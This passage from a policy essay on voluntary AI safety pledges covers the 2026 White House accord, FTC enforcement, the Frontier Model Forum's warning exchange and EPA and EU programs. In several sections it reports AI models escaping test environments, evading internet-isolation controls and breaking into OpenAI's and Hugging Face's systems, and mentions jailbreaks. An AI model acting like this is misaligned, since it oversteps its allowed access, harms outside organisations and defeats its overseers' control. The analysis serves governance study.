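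The scores could just as easily be too high, because the researchers could not check whether companies did what their documents described. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 92% score for provenance is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they passed most of those indicators automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

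The scores are thus better evidence of disclosure than of safety. They are still useful, because outsiders can only reward conduct they can see. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define success, fit each company's role, and require evidence that the public can verify, such as a report from each company six months after signing.

### The accord of September 2026

The next major White House pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did none of this. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". All six companies were on the Seoul list, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. The blogger thezvi reports in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that Microsoft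 and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign, and that it is unclear whether they declined or nobody asked them.

The accord recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
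3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The clause about hacking reflects recent events. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

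The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies objects that nobody can disprove a statement about what a company "believes" it "should" do. The official finds a firm promise only in the line that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This reading seems slightly too harsh, because the accord's closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", where "this" refers to the controls and audits, is also a promise, though it sets no date.

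According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the accord is 308 words long and contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name somebody to oversee the agreement. On 4 October, Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that Trump had chosen leaders for a new task force, which has no statutory authority.

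### Did the accord ask for anything new?

The newsletter AI Central says every signatory already had all four layers. It sees the labs' safety campaign as a way to burden smaller rivals, so it has reason to favor this claim, but thezvi, who welcomes the accord, mostly agrees. He can't imagine a frontier developer admitting that it had no internal controls or nobody to check them. He also thinks the board committee matters only if its members pay attention. OpenAI had such a committee before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and he thinks the committee either never heard what it needed to or failed to act.

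The external auditor is the most likely of the four to require new work. Several signatories already hired outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous abilities, but the accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's own controls, monitoring and detection work. A model can pass a test for biological knowledge even if the company's system for noticing a runaway agent is broken. If the signatories appointed auditors with real access, this requirement would be stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments.

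But the accord lets each company choose its auditor and decide what the auditor may see. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the same general complaint, that companies can set the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditor reports to the company's board and nobody has to publish the result, so a bad report might reach nobody outside the company. ISO 14001 at least gives a plant a certificate to show its customers, and INPO's confidential reports go to an insurer and can go to a regulator.

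The accord also omits much of what the companies promised in 2023, including public reporting, rewards for people who find flaws, and protection of model weights. The signatories had been asking for more. Earlier that September, according to AI Central, Anthropic's chief executive had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills.

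Townhall, a conservative outlet, takes a more favourable view in *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), arguing that the market enforces the accord because a company that releases an unsafe model risks lawsuits, lost customers and angry investors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Market penalties are real, but they fall on any company whose model causes visible harm, whether or not it signed, so they give a signatory no particular reason to pay for an audit that its customers will never read.

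The regular meetings may be worth more to the companies. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described them as "generally grading each other's homework", but the text mentions only meetings to agree on standards. If the companies also inspected one another, the arrangement would begin to resemble INPO. Thezvi thinks a White House invitation to hold the meetings greatly reduces the risk of an antitrust case, although it is not a formal exemption. That benefit could help competitors found a club, but it doesn't depend on whether they keep the club's rules.

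### Deception law as a penalty

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may violate it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the 2023 announcement, sets out the argument. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules. Some had claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States, and others with the advertising industry's own code. An AI company that falsely told the public it tested its models for certain risks would be in a similar position.

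To win, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material, meaning roughly that it could affect the consumer's choices. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* adds that the ban covers half-truths and implied claims. The commentary uses this to answer the objection that the 2023 pledges were vague, arguing that the FTC would look at the overall impression on an ordinary person, not at how a contract lawyer would read the wording. Several companies had also repeated the commitments on their own websites, which makes it easier to treat them as promises to customers.

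FTC enforcement would supply much of what the White House pledges lack. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, so it could discover shirking that researchers limited to public documents would miss. A company also couldn't escape liability by resigning from the pledge, because the offence would be what it said while it was a member. If the FTC didn't act, state attorneys general have almost the same powers under their own laws.

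The 2026 accord is a harder case for the FTC than the 2023 commitments. Suppose a signatory still has no external auditor after a year. The FTC could quote the statement that the companies "are committed" to the audits, and the claim that the four layers will give "customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. The company could answer that it never gave a date and is still looking for the right firm. If it had paid a consultant to review one part of its controls, it could claim to have kept the promise. It would probably also dispute that anybody chose its chatbot because of a document signed at the White House. The International Center for Law & Economics raises a similar difficulty in a separate dispute over the accuracy of AI systems. It examined what the main providers had told the public and concluded that the FTC might lack a viable case.

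The remedies for a first offence are also weak. Under the general ban, the FTC ordinarily gets an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. Google's $22.5 million settlement in 2012, a precedent the commentary links to, was a penalty for breaking such an order, and the sum was trivial for Google. In the example from the first section, a fine of 70 cut the chance of detection needed to deter shirking from two thirds to one fifth. With an order but no fine, the chance needed stays close to two thirds until the company has been caught once.

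A more basic limit is that deception law punishes companies for acting contrary to what they say, so a company can lower its risk by promising less. Anthropic, for example, openly dropped its pause pledge, after which a customer could hardly claim that the pledge was misleading. A developer that signs nothing avoids this risk entirely. Vigorous enforcement might therefore make existing pledges more honest but encourage companies to write vaguer ones or make none. The FTC could reduce that danger by focusing on specific factual claims, such as a statement that an outside body tested a model before release.

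### The Commission's inquiry

The 2023 commentary predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the commitments, partly because its then chair, Lina Khan, had insisted that the agency would use its existing powers on AI. The FTC appears not to have brought a case to enforce them. By October 2026, Khan was calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

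Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that under Trump, the FTC has brought fewer cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A broken safety pledge would fit the second category. But politics may matter more than legal categories. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration told the FTC to make sure that older investigations did not "unduly burden AI innovation". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

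Even so, the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers the day after the signing. The investigation had begun weeks earlier, so it can't have started as an attempt to enforce the accord. According to AI Central, it covers what the companies disclosed about a series of incidents involving their agents, and how well they contained them. The newsletter adds that the FTC plans to demand documents and testimony from executives, and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects the companies of using safety to shut out competitors, which gives him a reason to test their claims but not to push them towards stricter pledges.

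By the end of October the investigation had produced no public charge. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), dated 30 October, says the testimony and documents are still expected. Ferguson is also a vice chair of Trump's task force, which held its first meeting that week to consider how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. The Baker Botts paper lists the accord's audits and board committees as commitments and names no auditor that any company has appointed. The accord sets no deadline, so a signatory that has not appointed an auditor has not yet broken its pledge.

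## The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of six leading AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike the Seoul commitments and the White House pledges, it has a budget, a director and an admission test. Its members also exchange confidential warnings about their models, a benefit that outsiders cannot get by copying a public document. However, the Forum does not appear to check whether members keep their safety promises, and there is no sign that it has publicly criticised a member.

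### Founding, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, days after they accepted the White House commitments. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), they wanted it to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, and they invited other companies to join. In its launch text, the Forum also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to guide its strategy. By September 2026, the Forum's *Our mission* page described only an operating board of member company representatives. It is unclear whether the advisory board ever existed.

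Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the Forum under that operating board, and member fees fund it. The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and other business leagues. Such organizations may lobby for their members, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

Siviq, a website that reproduces non-profits' tax data, lists the Forum's 2024 revenue as $2.0 million and its expenses as $1.03 million. The year's surplus equals the Forum's net assets, so these are apparently its first full accounts, and it may spend considerably more now. If four to six members supplied all the revenue in equal shares, each paid roughly $330,000 to $500,000, a trivial sum for companies of their size. An organisation that spends $1 million a year can employ only a few people, whereas INPO has a permanent staff of 300. The Forum also has access to other research money.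 In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to work on AI security and evaluations.

### Getting in and staying in

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. It also needs a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and funding its safety work for at least three years.

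The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on a range of benchmarks or assessments of dangerous capabilities. A developer can therefore be up to a year behind the leader and still be eligible. The founders' original definition, from the launch announcement copied on Longterm Wiki, covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. Read literally, that would have admitted only the developer of the most capable model. The Forum says it chose the looser definition to bring in more companies that could contribute to its work.

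Governments applied no such test at Seoul, but the Forum may have applied its own generously. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their safety frameworks only in February 2025, around the Seoul deadline. By then Microsoft had been a member for a year and a half, and the other two for about nine months. They may have satisfied the Forum with earlier guidelines, since its criteria don't specifically require a framework. The Seoul deadline explains the timing of the frameworks better than the Forum's rules do. By February 2026, the Forum could report that every member had a framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

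These criteria all concern companies that want to join. The Forum has not published how it would find out that a member had stopped meeting them, or what it would do next. Its public rules provide for no audit, suspension or expulsion. Its bylaws may contain a procedure for removing members, but a penalty unknown to outsiders gives them no reason to trust the Forum's name. The criteria are also easy to satisfy on paper. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, for example, it could still say that its safety reviews "may" delay a release.

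The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports as of 10 September 2026. They cover subjects such as red-teaming, safety thresholds and third-party assessments, but none of the titles refers to an assessment of a member. Anyone may read them, so they are useful to the public but give a company no reason to join. A board of members' representatives would presumably have to approve any inspection of a member. That can't fully explain the lack of inspections, because INPO inspects its members' plants even though utility executives dominate its board. Unlike the utilities, however, the Forum's founders were not responding to a recent accident.

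### What the name is worth

Membership brings some reputational benefit. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), one of the indicators the Institute uses to rate AI companies, includes the Forum's information-sharing agreement in its evidence about members. An outside rater cannot see what the companies tell one another, so any credit it gives them is for signing the agreement.

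Forum membership is a more informative credential than a Seoul signature. All six members have published a safety framework, but only six of the other 14 Seoul signatories have. Members also scored higher on the 2023 pledges, though probably because of the kind of companies they already were. But membership doesn't help anyone choose between OpenAI and Meta, since both are members. The six companies are also so famous that a customer or regulator can find much better evidence of how one of them behaves than its membership.

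### Warnings that only members receive

In March 2025, every member signed an agreement to exchange safety information. Meserole calls it a "side agreement", so it is apparently separate from membership itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the information it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
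- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including evidence about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, adds that recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company may use a rival's warning to improve its own safeguards or tests, but not to build a more capable product.

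These warnings are a club good in Buchanan's strict sense. Google can fix a weakness that Anthropic discovered without making Anthropic less protected, and the members can keep the warning from everyone else. The exchange can also become crowded. Each additional recipient brings new discoveries but makes a leak more likely, and attackers can use a leaked jailbreak until every affected company has fixed it.

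Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped alert researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures since the agreement. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many warnings members had exchanged or which flaws they had fixed, and outsiders cannot verify the claim.

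The most valuable exchange may be one that protects the members' own products. In adversarial distillation, somebody trains a model on another company's outputs without permission, copying its abilities but not its safeguards. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business commentary relaying Bloomberg's coverage, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways to detect it. The commentary is a weak source, though the Forum had published a brief on the subject that February. Meserole told Congress that the missing safeguards make distillation a security threat. It also costs the companies money, so each has a strong private reason to cooperate.

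Members have weaker reasons to report flaws in their own models. The agreement enables them to share information but apparently does not oblige them to, so a member could accept warnings while withholding its own discoveries, and the others would rarely find out. Each has some reason to warn its rivals, because they may return the favour and because an accident at one company can damage the reputation of all. But describing a flaw in one's own model to five competitors is risky. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon researchers allegedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which led the US government to impose export controls on it. It isn't known whether that finding passed through the Forum. A company's lawyers will want to know exactly who may hear about a flaw that could have such consequences.

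### Would losing access hurt?

The Forum could in principle exclude a member that broke its safety promises from this exchange. Suppose, with invented figures, that access saves a company $10 million a year in security work. If each year's money counts for nine tenths as much as the previous year's, as in the Seoul list calculation, all its future access is worth $100 million. A company certain to be caught would run a promised test that cost $20 million rather than skip it and lose access. It would still refuse to delay a leading model if the delay cost several hundred million. The true value of access could be higher or lower, but all six members are rich enough to find many flaws on their own. Meserole adds that many frontier developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would remain open to an excluded company.

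Exclusion would also hurt the members that imposed it. If all six contribute equally, each remaining member would lose a fifth of the warnings it now receives from the other five. The excluded company would keep running models with flaws that its competitors knew about, and an accident there could harm all of them. Suspending a nuclear plant from INPO creates a similar problem, but INPO can first lower the plant's grade and complain to the utility's board. The Forum has published no such intermediate steps. It has a club good but no visible rule that makes access depend on good conduct.

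### Whom to admit

The Forum must choose between staying small and selective and admitting the developers most likely to cause trouble. Admitting them would let it reach them with warnings and advice, but would make membership a weaker sign of good conduct to outsiders. The frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 give a rough idea of how much weaker.

| Possible membership | Companies | With a safety framework | With conditions for halting both development and deployment |
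|---|---|---|---|
| The present members | 6 | 6 (100%) | 5 (83%) |
| Adding the other Seoul signatories that have a framework | 12 | 12 (100%) | 6 (50%) |
| All the Seoul signatories | 20 | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |

The middle row would add xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. All have published a framework, but only G42's has conditions for halting both development and deployment. Admitting them might still be worthwhile, because a company with a poor safety policy can fix a jailbreak that someone reports to it.

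Harrison Dupré pointed out in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* that Meta and xAI were both missing at the launch. Meta joined with Amazon on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. xAI is still not a member. Its models are unlikely to be the obstacle, since it signed the White House accord alongside the other leading developers. Its safety record would be more of a problem, because it released Grok 4 without a safety report. But outsiders don't know whether xAI ever applied, which makes membership less useful as a credential. Customers have little reason to hold a company's absence against it if they can't tell whether the Forum refused the company or the company wasn't interested.

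Companies outside the Forum can also join other respectable groups. Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that xAI joined roughly 35 founding partners, including Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft, in an alliance for open AI security tools in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reports that Mistral AI is a founding member of a coalition with Nvidia to build open models. Neither group is a direct substitute for the Forum, since Nvidia's coalition develops products and Microsoft evidently sees no conflict in belonging to both the alliance and the Forum. But a company can announce that it has joined an alliance for secure AI, and few people will ask how that differs from joining the Forum.

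Chinese developers would be harder to admit. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, relays reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and Meta's frontier model had both escaped their testing environments. The makers of Kimi K3 would presumably have benefited from a warning about such escapes as much as Meta. But the members use the Forum partly to defend themselves against copying by Chinese companies, and Meserole has asked the government for guidance on what export-control law allows companies to share. Antitrust law, however, limits how far competitors may exclude one another.

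The Forum may have found a partial solution. In February 2026 it announced plans to pilot voluntary information-sharing with frontier developers that aren't members, though it is unclear whether the pilot has begun. The Forum could then warn xAI about a jailbreak without vouching for xAI's safety record. But companies would have less reason to join, and exclusion would become an even weaker threat. The trade seems worthwhile if the Forum cares more about spreading warnings than about disciplining its members.

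### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that year in which their models got out of test environments. The Forum's agreement seems to cover events like these, since it includes weaknesses that compromise a model's security and worrying forms of autonomy.

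The Forum had published advice on the security of AI agents on 3 June, the month before. Meserole summarised it for Congress the next day. He said that a model's behaviour is hard to predict, so developers should also put firm controls on the environment in which an agent runs and the tools it can use, and give it no more freedom than its task requires. OpenAI's models then exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. OpenAI may not have had time to act on the advice in a few weeks, and its staff may already have known all of it. Either way, the Forum had no published procedure for checking whether a member had followed its advice.

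It is unknown whether the Forum warned its other members, because the exchange is confidential. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI about what had happened. If any of them worked for member companies, they had evidently not learned enough through the exchange.

The Forum does not appear to have investigated. OpenAI reviewed the incident under the oversight of its safety and security committee. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings and publish their own assessments. OpenAI and the two research groups published reports on 26 August, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The public therefore got independent accounts, but from investigators OpenAI had brought in.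 At Peach Bottom, INPO assembled a panel of industry advisers for the utility. The Forum could perhaps have assembled a similar panel of engineers from its other five members, though OpenAI might not have wanted Google's staff reading its logs.

The Forum's list of publications on 10 September contained nothing about the incidents. Its two briefs from July dealt with testing models in several languages and with agents that use biological tools. The Forum later released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which rates a jailbreak by how much dangerous ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone could discover and use it. The framework is designed for people getting around a model's safeguards, so it does not directly address models that break out of a test.

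Even so, the framework is a good example of what the Forum can do. In July, Anthropic had published a draft scale with four very similar factors, after complaining that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Within months the Forum had produced a version that executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly welcomed. The Forum quoted nobody from Meta, though this may not be significant. Developers still define their capability thresholds in incompatible ways, so a shared scale for even one kind of risk is progress towards the common measurement that Green considers so useful in weak clubs. The Forum says it will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December.

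People who wanted the companies to coordinate on something more demanding turned to governments. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the world lacks such tools. Their concern was the speed of AI research in general, not how the Forum handled the incidents. But the statement suggests that, three years after the Forum's founding, many people inside these companies did not expect it to help them slow down together.

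### The case for a forum that does not police

The Forum could fairly reply that it was not designed to police anyone. Its founders asked it to promote research, develop good practices and share information. In its May brief, the Forum distinguishes information-sharing, a continuing and usually voluntary exchange, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event serious enough to qualify. It treats incident response as a third task, led mainly by the company concerned. In slides presented at a government workshop two days later, the Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". On this view, OpenAI was right to lead the response in July, and the Forum's job was to help other members learn from it.

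There is a practical argument for keeping these tasks apart. According to the brief, information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that what they disclose will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. This matters most for near-misses, which may be too minor for a formal report but can still show other developers where their own controls might fail. An engineer at Anthropic would probably be less frank about a near-miss if the people listening could use it to expel the company.

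INPO's experience supports only part of this argument. INPO inspects and grades its members, and they still exchange reports of their mistakes, so one organisation can handle both grading and information sharing. However, Philadelphia Electric did keep facts from INPO, and the Forum's members have more to fear from one another than the utilities did because they compete for the same customers. The Forum may well be right that its members would be somewhat less candid if it graded them.

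But this division of work protects the public only if someone else enforces the rules. Harrison Dupré called the Forum "mostly symbolic" in 2023 because no government could enforce its rules. The agreement and the jailbreak scale have since made that description too harsh, but still no one can enforce the rules. Some of the Forum's advice would also limit outside demands on its members. It wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, drafted with help from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Each suggestion is sensible enough on its own, and the Forum does not consider any of this lobbying, but legislators should still read it as advice from an association whose members fund it and sit on its board.

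The Forum could give outsiders more evidence without becoming a regulator. Each year it could publish how many serious warnings members exchanged and how long they typically took to fix the flaws, without naming any company. Members might resist even that, and averages would not expose an individual company that was slow. But outsiders could then judge whether the exchange was making the models safer.

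## Legal rewards for members of voluntary programs

The AI programs described so far give members little that they would mind losing. A government can offer more by inspecting members less often, accepting membership as evidence that a firm obeys the law, or protecting members when they are sued. It can also deny these benefits to outsiders and withdraw them from members that shirk, whether or not customers care about membership.

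How much the benefits are worth depends on the law behind them. Fewer inspections mean nothing to a firm that nobody inspects, and protection in court is worth only what the firm would otherwise expect to lose there. (A government can also make membership compulsory, as American law does for most stockbrokers through FINRA, their self-regulatory body, but then the program is no longer voluntary.)

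### The Environmental Protection Agency's programs

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent years offering lighter regulation as a reward, and few firms took it up. In 2008 ISO 14001 had about ten times as many American members as Performance Track, the agency's flagship voluntary program, even though the two had similar requirements and only Performance Track could offer relief from regulation. To explain this gap, Coglianese and Nash compared Performance Track with a much easier EPA program, 33/50, and a much harder one, Project XL.

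| Program | What a firm had to do to join | What it received | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (1991–1995) | Write a short letter promising to reduce its releases of at least one of 17 chemicals, by any amount | A certificate | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track (from 2000) | Have an independently assessed management system and a good legal record, promise four improvements, and complete a 22-page application | A logo, low priority for routine inspections, and minor exemptions | 548 in October 2008 |
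| Project XL (from 1995) | Negotiate an agreement with the EPA, state and local officials, and community and environmental groups | Waivers from environmental rules | About 50 |

The EPA never checked whether companies in 33/50 did what their letters promised. Up to 40% of them received certificates even though the agency could not find a measurable commitment in their letters. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but more than a quarter of the reduction came before the program began. Coglianese and Nash also cite a 2006 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, which excluded two chemicals that an international treaty was already phasing out and found that the program had not reduced emissions of the others in most industries.

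Performance Track was a more serious program. EPA staff visited about 10% of members each year and published members' annual progress reports. They also repeatedly removed facilities that fell short, whereas Responsible Care in the 1990s and INPO up to 2007 had expelled nobody. But the rewards were small. Members could file some air-pollution reports less often and store hazardous waste for 180 days instead of 90. The EPA estimated the savings at about $1,350 a year for the average facility. Some managers told Coglianese and Nash that they did not want to store waste for longer because doing so made spills and lawsuits more likely.

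Project XL offered much more. Intel's agreement spared a chip factory in Arizona 30 to 50 permit reviews a year, which by one estimate saved Intel millions of dollars. But companies in 11 of the earliest projects spent an average of about $350,000 on each proposal, and a final agreement took 26 months on average. President Clinton had predicted 50 agreements within the first year, but the EPA took five years to reach that number. By then about half the members were public bodies such as cities and sewer authorities.

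Coglianese and Nash then looked at all 29 national programs of this kind that the EPA was running in 2004. They rated each from 1 to 3 for how hard it was to join and how much it offered. All three of the hardest programs offered high benefits, and none of the easiest did. On average, the harder a program was to join, the fewer members it had. At one extreme, SunWise, which gave schools teaching materials about the dangers of the sun, required little more than an online form and had about 13,000 members. At the other, Sustainable Futures offered chemical companies relief from some testing rules if they took a training course and submitted several risk assessments, but only three businesses had qualified after nearly three years.

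These averages are weak evidence on their own. America has many more schools than companies inventing new chemicals, and SunWise alone accounts for much of the easy programs' lead. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that they could not control for such differences with so few programs. Their cleanest comparison is between two levels of one program on indoor air in schools, which offered similar benefits to the same school districts. The easier level had 54 members and the harder one 44. This suggests that demanding entry rules deterred some potential members, though not many in that case. The three detailed case studies are stronger evidence because they show what firms had to spend to obtain each reward.

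### The cost of screening

Coglianese and Nash argue that agencies attach such demanding conditions to rewards meant to attract firms in order to protect themselves. An agency that praises a factory, or excuses it from a rule, looks foolish or corrupt if the factory then has an accident. Legislators may hold hearings or cut the program's budget. The agency also knows less about the factory than its managers do, so the more it gives a firm, the more it wants to find out first, through longer applications, visits, and in Project XL the consent of local and environmental groups. These checks take time and money, and for many firms the burden outweighed the reward.

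Performance Track's critics gave the EPA good reason to be nervous. When the agency proposed further benefits for members in 2005, the Natural Resources Defense Council objected to reduced monitoring and reporting. The Environmental Integrity Project and 30 other groups asked the agency to delay the benefits until it could show that the gains to society justified them. In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General found that some members had worse records on compliance or toxic releases than their sector's average. The agency ended the program in 2009, the year after Coglianese and Nash wrote.

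In the example from the first section, membership was worth 30 and compliance cost 20, so an honest member gained 10 and the club had to catch two thirds of shirkers. Suppose a legal reward raises the value of membership to 45, but the agency adds screening that costs each member another 20 a year. An honest member now gains only 5, so fewer firms will join. Those that do join have a stronger reason to keep the rules, because a member caught shirking loses 45 instead of 30. Screening costs them the same whether or not they comply, so the required chance of detection falls to 20/45, or 44%.

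Coglianese and Nash care most about the size of the club, and conclude that governments should expect very little from such programs. That is reasonable when thousands of plants pollute and most of them stay outside. In frontier AI, however, a handful of companies account for most of the risk, and any of them could easily afford $350,000 for an application. The 26-month wait would be a bigger obstacle, since a frontier model may be out of date long before then. A voluntary AI safety program that screened its members as Project XL did would therefore have to approve a developer's procedures in advance rather than each new model.

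### What signing the EU code buys

The European Union has come closest to offering AI developers a legal reward. Since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

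A company that signs may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. Signing doesn't create a formal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for official European technical standards. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty because it will mainly check whether they keep to the code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

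Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. There is no public sign that the European Commission has treated Meta more harshly than the signatories, but it has had little time to do so because its power to fine these companies began only in August 2026.

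### How California's bill lost its reward

California considered a much larger reward and then removed nearly all of it. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally proposed that private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which nobody would be liable if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The analysis describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious faults, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not win damages from either the company or the software's developer.

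McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace this defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless it found evidence to the contrary. This would probably have helped developers less than it sounds, since plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway. By January 2026 legislators had rewritten the bill around a state commission, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that they removed the presumption.

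The text of *SB 813* that became law on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a developer almost no legal benefit for having its models independently verified. By 2028 a state agency must set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and when they can lose that status. No developer has to hire one. The state does not endorse the models they assess, and the law contains no exemption or lighter inspection for a developer that passes. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

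That clause is the closest the law comes to a reward, and the reward is small. The Consumer Attorneys of California had pointed out in 2025 that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of care. The clause refers to whether an audit was performed, not whether the developer passed it, so a claimant could presumably use a bad result against the developer. It also doesn't require the auditor to be a designated organisation, which reduces the advantage of hiring one.

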